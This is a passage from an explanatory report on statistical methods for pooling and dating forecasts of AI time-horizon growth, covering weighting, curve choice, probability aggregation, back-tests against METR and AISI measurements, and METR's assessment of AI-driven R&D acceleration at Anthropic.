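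The median is less sensitive than the mean to one very wrong estimate. For example, if the SWE-bench doubling time were half as long, the mean would fall from 3.7 to 3.1 months, while the median would stay the same. However, the median of three to five independent, equally precise estimates has a standard error 9–20% larger than the mean's. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the difference is only 1–3%, because neither the median nor the mean can remove the error they share.

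*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of forecasting research, finds little consensus on whether the mean or the median works better. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall. Some studies favour trimmed means when forecasts vary widely, but dropping the highest and lowest of three or four estimates just gives the median, and with five it leaves the average of the middle three.

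Shrinkage is a compromise between estimated and equal weights. Clemen and Winkler's 1986 comparison includes a version that starts by assuming the forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated. The forecaster chooses how many past observations this assumption counts for, and the real data then move the weights away from equality. This method was among the best they compared. Capability trends have no record of past errors, so the method gives them equal weights.

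A panel of five forecasts has ten pairwise correlations. The recent paper *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* simplifies the problem for small panels by replacing all the correlations with one common value. The method outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with limited histories, but it needs some history to estimate skill, and trend studies lack that history.

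Ignoring the correlation altogether leads to overconfidence. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) combined 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Their model allowed for correlation between the answers and outperformed models that treated them as independent, which were overconfident.

If some studies are more alike than others, a forecaster can group them first. METR's doubling time of 89 days is for software tasks, while AISI's 143 days and Lyptus's 173 days are both for hacking tasks. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 within hacking and none between hacking and software, the two hacking estimates count as 1.25 independent estimates. Giving software a weight of 1 and hacking a weight of 1.25 produces a pooled doubling time of 122 days, compared with 130 days when all three studies have equal weight. Even if the hacking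 errors were perfectly correlated, the pooled doubling time would fall only to 118 days.

Overlap between estimates affects the pooled figure modestly and its uncertainty more. With three to five trends, it is sensible to remove estimates that reuse the same data, group closely related ones, and give each group equal weight. A study should get much less weight only for a reason that doesn't depend on its result, such as very poor human timings. The uncertainty interval should reflect the effective number of estimates.

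### How AI Futures chose its doubling time

Forecasters often set weights by judgement instead. AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One input to this forecast is the current doubling time of METR's time horizon. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median for it from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

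AI Futures Project gives three reasons for the change. METR's new suite showed faster growth than the old one, and newly evaluated models continued the fast trend since 2024. AI Futures Project had also further analysed the doubling time implied by the existing data. All three reasons rest on METR's measurements, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't describe their medians as weighted averages, but one can calculate the weights that would produce them. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 6.4 months since 2019 and 3.6 since 2024, so the old median of 5.5 months corresponds to a 27% weight on the recent trend. On the new suite, the doubling times are 6.5 and 2.9 months, and the new medians correspond to weights of 60% for Kokotajlo and 45% for Lifland. Switching suites with the weight still at 27% would have lowered the median only to 5.2 months,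 so most of the revision came from giving recent progress more weight.

The remaining difference between the two forecasters is also about weights. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland says his sense is that Kokotajlo gives a bit less weight to a return towards the older, slower trend. Using a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast moves the date from June to October 2028. The required time horizon matters more. Kokotajlo's median is one year of human work at 80% success, and Lifland's is 125 years. Using Lifland's median as well moves the date to December 2029.

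Forecasters can use judgement to weigh evidence that no pooling formula includes. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A forecaster can take this into account even though it has no standard error. AI Futures also considered the rapid growth in coding agents' use and revenue, and gave a little weight to company researchers' predictions.

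The main risk is counting the same evidence twice. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models that supported a shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo also cites how impressive it was as his reason for lowering the required horizon from three years to one. Both changes bring the forecast date closer. A strong model can be evidence for both, but if METR's very uncertain measurement of Opus 4.6 was too high, that error may have affected the forecast through both changes.

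Judgements can also be unstable. In the replies to the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first places his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he says that he is close to Lifland on automated coding and that his views aren't very stable on reflection.

Judgemental forecasts can also agree because they share a structure. According to METR's February 2026 report, one of METR's researchers had published a timelines model that simplifies the AI Futures model. If the two models give similar dates, that is partly because their assumptions are similar.

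An equally weighted average is a useful point of comparison. Averaging METR's rates since 2019 and since 2024 gives a doubling time of 4.8 months on the old suite and 4.3 on the new one, a decrease of about 10%. Lifland's median fell by 18% and Kokotajlo's by 27%, although both ended close to 4.3 months. Models released after METR's January figures may justify some of these larger decreases. Forecasters who write down the equal-weight figure first, then record the reason and data behind each departure from it, can check whether they have counted the same evidence more than once.

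## Turning a pooled rate into a dated forecast

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target:

time to target = D × log₂(H / h₀)

The time to reach a target horizon is D × log₂(H/h₀), where D is the doubling time, H is the target horizon and h₀ is the current horizon. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the target is a work-month of 167 hours. Reaching the target requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, which takes about 440 days at the pooled doubling time of 130 days. The HKSJ interval for the doubling time, 55 to 307 days, gives a range of about 186 to 1,040 days, or six months to almost three years. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the range is about 250 to 790 days.

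These days are counted from the release of the model with the 16-hour horizon. A forecaster who starts counting five months later, on the day of writing, gets a date five months too late.

The right doubling time also depends on the domain being forecast. The 440-day forecast uses an average doubling time across software and hacking. For software alone, the adjusted doubling time of 97 days gives about 330 days. For a domain nobody has measured, the prediction interval of 41 to 410 days for the doubling time gives a range of 140 to 1,390 days.

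### The starting level and the target

If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. A horizon of one work-month is 570 days away if the current horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, and 310 days away if it is 32 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the newest models, was "at least 16 hours", so a forecast that starts from 16 is probably too late.

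For most models, METR's intervals imply a standard error of about half a doubling. Including that error widens the 250-to-790-day range to about 225 to 830 days. Using the 0.93 doublings implied by Claude Opus 4.6's interval widens it to about 170 to 920 days. Both ranges are slightly too narrow because they treat the errors in the starting level and the doubling time as independent. If METR has overestimated the newest horizon, the starting level is too high and the trend line is too steep, and both errors make the forecast date earlier.

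An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by the same number of days for any target, while an error in the doubling time shifts it more for more distant targets. The starting level's standard error of 0.93 doublings amounts to about 120 days. The uncertainty in the doubling time amounts to about 130 days for the work-month target, but about 540 days for a target 14 doublings away. Better measurements of today's models would therefore help near-term forecasts more than distant ones.

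A 167-hour horizon may also be too low a target for the forecaster's purpose, because a model that reaches it still fails half of all month-long tasks. If the forecaster needs 80% success, and 80% horizons remain four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the date is another 260 to 340 days later. If the forecast instead starts from the two-hour horizon in OpenAI's data on real research work, the work-month is 830 days away.

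### Doublings that speed up or slow down

The formula assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last one. If each doubling instead takes r times as long as the one before, N doublings take

D × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, and the first doubling takes 130 days. The distant target is 250,000 hours, or 125 years of human work, which is Eli Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding.

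| Each doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 390 days | 2.7 years |
| The same time | 440 days | 5.0 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 495 days | 9.9 years |

The shape of growth matters much less than the uncertainty in the doubling time for the work-month forecast, but it changes the answer for the distant target by a factor of almost four. The growth in the top row also can't continue forever, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 1,300 days.

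### Four curves for the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tested how well the data can distinguish such shapes. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each student an ability and each exam question a difficulty. He treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people and on a random component, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The models' abilities follow a curve over time.

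Moss tried four curves. The linear one corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the quadratic one to accelerating growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fit METR's results about equally well, but they predict very different dates for reaching a given horizon at 50% success:

| Curve | One month, mean date (95% interval) | 125 years, mean date (95% interval) |
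|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date, but the data barely constrained that date.

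The dates in the table seem to be based on a calendar month of about 730 hours rather than a working month of 167 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027 and 730 hours around June 2028. Only the later date is near Moss's September 2028. The definition of a month therefore changes the forecast by about nine months, almost as much as the choice between the linear and quadratic curves.

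A commenter from METR's side pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only results from the enlarged suite. The commenter expected most of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all the curves to the combined data. They still fitted about equally well, though the early models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve captures well.

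### A dispute about 80% success

Moss also claimed that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long. He distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. It can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of tasks picked at random. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. It is also more useful for predicting success on real tasks.

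Moss had assumed that METR's figures were for tasks of average difficulty. METR's side replied that its method is closer to the random-task version, because it fits each success curve to all the tasks of a given length together. Moss accepted the correction but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition exactly.

The estimates still differ widely. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and found horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had included tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. Errors in those estimates make the tasks seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

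Moss's linear curve reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in either February 2029 or October 2030, depending on how 80% success is defined. The formula predicts this gap, since a factor of 22 is 4.5 doublings, or 19 months. A forecast about reliable AI therefore has to include its definition of 80% success.

### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, starts to slow at its inflection point, and then levels off. METR had reported that such a curve put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

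Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. However, they measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. On a linear scale, the latest few models determine almost the whole fit, and the growth from seconds to minutes barely affects it. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on data left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

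Later measurements are above this curve's ceiling. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2.3 hours on the old suite and 3.6 on the new one, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 5 hours on the old suite or 7 on the new one. METR has since estimated horizons of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview.

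Their more detailed model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is base-model capability and r is reasoning quality, meaning the model's trained ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

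Ge and colleagues also prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can produce long periods of near-exponential growth. Each new technology takes over as an older one levels off. Growth slows as more technologies pass their inflection points and stops after the last one. METR's chart would therefore show a straight line whether breakthroughs are going to continue or the latest one is about to run out.

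The disagreement is about whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time, and METR's chart can't show that. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are.

### Averaging over growth curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can average their forecasts. The probability of reaching the target by date t is

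P(t) = Σ wⱼPⱼ(t)

where Pⱼ(t) is the probability according to curve j, and the weights wⱼ add up to one. Each weight is proportional to the curve's prior probability multiplied by how well it has predicted the data. If four curves start with 25% each and one of them predicts new data twice as well as the others, its weight rises to 40%.

The prior strongly affects forecasts for distant targets. The table shows the probability of reaching a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030, with each of Moss's date ranges modeled as a normal distribution.

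| Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 39% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 78% |

Scores on held-out results are an unreliable basis for weighting the curves. Moss scored each curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. Taken literally, that would make the best curve e⁶, or about 400, times as credible as the worst. But repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, so adding up their scores exaggerates the evidence. Scores of this kind are also usually computed by leaving out one result at a time. The fit still includes the AI model's other results, which show how capable it is, so the scores barely test how well a curve predicts new models.

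A better test is to fit each curve to older models and score its predictions for newer ones. There are few newer models to predict, and the curves stay close together for the first year or so, but they should separate later. Moss's quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before the linear curve, which is 2.3 doublings lower at that point. A horizon measured to within half a doubling would then clearly favour one curve, but METR's present tasks can't measure horizons close to a month.

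Until then, forecasters have to set the weights mostly by their judgement of what drives progress, including whether spending on computing power can keep growing and whether AI speeds up its own development. They should state these weights so that readers can substitute their own.

### Three ways to combine date forecasts

Averaging over curves is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that several forecasts give to each date. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates at which the forecasts reach the same probability. If one forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and another gives a 10% chance by 2029, the combined forecast gives a 10% chance by 2028. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the probability densities and rescales it so that the total probability is one.

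Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of one year, one centred on the start of 2028 and the other on the start of 2032. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.2 years. The other two methods give a single peak at the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of one year. The linear pool puts 16% of its probability within a year of the start of 2030. The other two methods put 68% there, although both forecasters considered those dates fairly unlikely.

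Quantile averaging and logarithmic pooling give different results when one forecaster is less certain than another. In the right-hand column, the 2032 forecast has a standard deviation of three years.

| Method | Both standard deviations 1 year | Standard deviations 1 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Mean 2030, SD 2.2 years | Mean 2030, SD 3.0 years |
| Average of quantiles | Mean 2030, SD 1.0 year | Mean 2030, SD 2.0 years |
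| Logarithmic pool | Mean 2030, SD 1.0 year | Mean 2028.4, SD 1.3 years |

The logarithmic pool moves towards the more confident forecaster, which is a good thing only if that forecaster really knows more.

In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues show that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging quantiles always give forecasts with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. They tested both methods on growth and inflation predictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better whether the linear pool was too narrow or too wide.

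Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found that averaging experts' quantiles gave the most precise forecasts across 49 studies of expert judgement but reduced statistical accuracy. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged forecasts were statistically accurate.

The width of the original forecasts probably matters most. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that linear pooling tends to add spread, which helps explain why it works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Forecasts of AI progress usually leave out errors in human task times and in the choice of curve, so they are probably too narrow and would benefit from the extra spread.

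Gneiting and Ranjan also studied a more flexible rule, the beta-transformed linear pool, which can make the combined forecast wider or narrower as needed. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to forecasts of when something will happen, which have the same form as a dated AI forecast. With F₁ and F₂ as the two forecasts' probabilities that the event has happened by time t, the combined probability is

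B(wF₁(t) + (1 − w)F₂(t))

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. When both of the beta distribution's parameters equal one, B changes nothing and the result is the linear pool. Otherwise the forecaster has to estimate the parameters from past forecasts and outcomes. Meteorologists have plenty of those, but nobody has a comparable record for AI milestones.

The best way to combine AI forecasts depends on why they differ. If they are noisy estimates of the same doubling time, it is better to pool the doubling times first and then convert the result to a date, as with the 130 days. METR's doubling time alone would put the work-month 300 days away, and Lyptus's would put it 585 days away. Pooling them as estimates of one average trend gives a single central date, much as averaging quantiles does.

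If the forecasts represent rival theories, such as continued growth and a plateau, the linear pool is the right choice because it keeps both possibilities, with a peak for each. Averaging quantiles also fails when one forecast gives some chance that the target will never be reached. A forecast with a 30% chance of "never" has no date for any probability above 70%, so above that level there is no date to average with the other forecast's.

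### Combining probabilities for a single event

Many forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as AI reaching a work-month horizon by the end of 2027. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%, the mean is 30%. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%. For a yes-or-no event, this is the logarithmic pool with equal weights.

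The gap is larger for small probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, considers two experts who say 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, while the mean probability is 5.5%. The post recommends the mean probability for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. That fits the rule for rival theories, because if only one expert is right and it is equally likely to be either, the chance of the event is the average of their probabilities. The geometric mean makes more sense when both experts have noisy readings of the same evidence.

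Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that the mean of different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, as is any other weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average is too cautious, because each forecaster has allowed for missing information that another may have. Ranjan and Gneiting propose correcting the average with the beta transform, and they illustrate the method on forecasts of rain.

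A simpler correction, called extremizing, pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1 by raising the odds to a power a:

combined odds = (geometric mean of the odds)^a

When *a* is 2.5, odds of 1 to 3 become about 1 to 16, so a probability of 25% becomes 6%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses that value of *a* as an illustration.

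Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested this formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. It did better than several widely used methods. According to the LessWrong post *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean, the median and the beta-transformed average, and the formula outperformed them even though the data didn't meet its statistical assumptions.

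### When extremizing is unjustified

Extremizing works when forecasters have different evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) contains a model that shows why. Suppose two analysts are estimating the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. Before seeing any data, they consider every default rate equally likely. Each then looks at two past loans, finds that both defaulted, and reports 75%.

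| Past loans seen by both analysts | Different loans seen in total | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 83% |
| 1 | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% |

If the analysts looked at the same two loans, the second report adds nothing and the combined probability should stay at 75%. Shared evidence can even justify a less extreme forecast than the average. Suppose both analysts saw the same loan default. Each also saw a different second loan, and only the first analyst's defaulted. They report 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%, but two defaults in three loans imply 60%.

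In a more general version of the model, the total weight on several equally good forecasts equals their effective number, which falls as their evidence becomes more correlated. A total above one pushes the combined forecast away from the starting probability, while a total of one has no such effect. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 have a total weight of only 1.15. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends extremizing more when the experts' information overlaps less.

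Most forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's measurements, so their evidence overlaps heavily. If three forecasters who have all studied METR's chart each give a 25% chance of a work-month horizon by some date, the combined forecast should stay close to 25%. Lowering it to 6% would treat the data they share as three independent sets of evidence.

Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues' 2017 model pushes away from the probability that everyone would give without any evidence, which need not be 50%. If that starting probability were 10%, a combined forecast of 25% would already be high, and independent evidence should move it higher. Unlike rare weather, a first-ever AI milestone has no obvious starting probability.

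A forecaster also needs past results to choose a. The 2017 study fitted its models to more than a million loans and about 73,000 used cars. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original judgements had been much too extreme. Without a record of resolved forecasts about AI horizons, leaving a at 1 is safer.

The same caution applies to a whole distribution of dates. Raising the odds to the power 2.5 at every date lowers the probability of reaching the milestone by early dates and raises it for late dates, which narrows the forecast around its median by a factor of roughly 2.5. Most dated AI forecasts already leave out some sources of error, so narrowing them would make them more overconfident.

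## How trend-based forecasts have turned out

Few forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates, so few can be scored. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Of the forecasts that have come due, most of those for time horizons predicted slower progress than occurred, while two for scores on a fixed benchmark predicted faster progress than occurred.

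### One year on METR's chart

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, and METR put its horizon at 12 hours. The table shows the horizon a forecaster starting from 60 minutes would have predicted for the day Opus 4.6 came out.

| Assumed doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's headline figure in 2025 | 3.1 hours |
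| 4.7 months, from 2024 models only | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 7.2 hours |
| Measured by METR | 12 hours (95% interval 5–66) |

The 7-month forecast was too low by a factor of almost four and fell outside the interval for Opus 4.6. Forecasts using either end of METR's published interval for the doubling time, 166 and 240 days, would also have missed, at 4.2 and 2.7 hours. The 4-month forecast fell inside the interval for Opus 4.6 and almost matched the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found when it left out the public tasks.

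METR had warned of this kind of error in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the original chart, saying there were reasons to think recent trends would predict better than those from before 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported it. Those rates would have given a forecast of 4.8 to 14 hours, which includes the measured value.

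Opus 4.6's measured time horizon of 12 hours is moderate evidence against a 7-month doubling time. The models METR has measured scatter around the trend by about 0.66 doublings, and the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error of about 0.93 doublings. Given both errors, the 12-hour result is about 3.5 times as likely if the doubling time is 4 months as if it is 7. Someone who had given the 7-month doubling time an 80% chance and the 4-month one 20% should have lowered the first figure to about 53%.

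One outcome can't establish the new rate. Growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours implies a doubling time of 3.2 months, but the ends of Opus 4.6's interval imply 4.9 and 1.9 months. The estimate also depends on the end date. Lee notes that the previous leader, GPT-5.2, came out two months earlier with half of Opus 4.6's horizon. A test that ended then would have given a doubling time of 3.7 months. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

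### Models above both of AISI's trends

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI capability on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends in AISI's tests. AISI had checked that the February trend didn't depend on any one model, but the check covered only past models, so it couldn't show whether later ones would follow the trend.

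The size of the miss is hard to measure because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few for a precise horizon, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At the 4.7-month doubling time, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026. AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

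Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. It completed an attack on the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A forecast about "the best model in April" could therefore resolve differently depending on the checkpoint.

METR's software tasks had the same problem with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump on a capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, and so forecast 87 hours, up from Opus 4.6's 12. If the time horizon had instead kept doubling every four months, it would have reached 17 hours in the two months between the models. METR's result, "at least 16 hours", is consistent with both forecasts.

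### Panels, a scenario and benchmark scores

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of specialists and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, how well AI would do on several tests by 2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reported the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual results.

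| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and skill at forecasting other subjects didn't help. The four outcomes aren't independent tests, since the same advances in language models raised all of them.

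*AI 2027*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at first made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%.

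Pimpale and colleagues (2025) tested six extrapolation methods on 38 past models before making new forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The method they chose predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. The researchers had thought the forecast might be too low, because it left out recent gains from giving models more computing time per task.

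Horizons on METR's software tasks exceeded most forecasts in the same year that scores on this software benchmark fell short of two forecasts. A likely reason is that benchmark scores have a ceiling, often below 100%. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which frontier models have scored 88–93% since 2024 because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near such a ceiling, a large gain in ability adds only a few points. A back-test on benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about how well horizons can be extrapolated.

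### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the pace has changed again comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. TheZvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

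METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. TheZvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

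The result depends heavily on analytical choices. Reasonable alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published interval, which starts at 1.5, excludes some of the lower ones. Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. Overall, METR judged the pace to be "around twice" the earlier one and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

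The 80% is a judgement, and the staff surveys do little to support it. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises similar doubts about an earlier poll, in which staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold.

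Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. TheZvi reports that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The top of his range meets the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. TheZvi also places the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose creators had graded it as running too fast less than a year earlier. Although the two comparisons use different measures, they show that a verdict on a forecast can reverse within a year.

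### Objections to the study

The most serious objection is that outsiders can't check it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he shared many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made checking harder. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he argues that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

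An earlier disclosure suggests how much redaction can matter. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

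There are smaller concerns about the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. A member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

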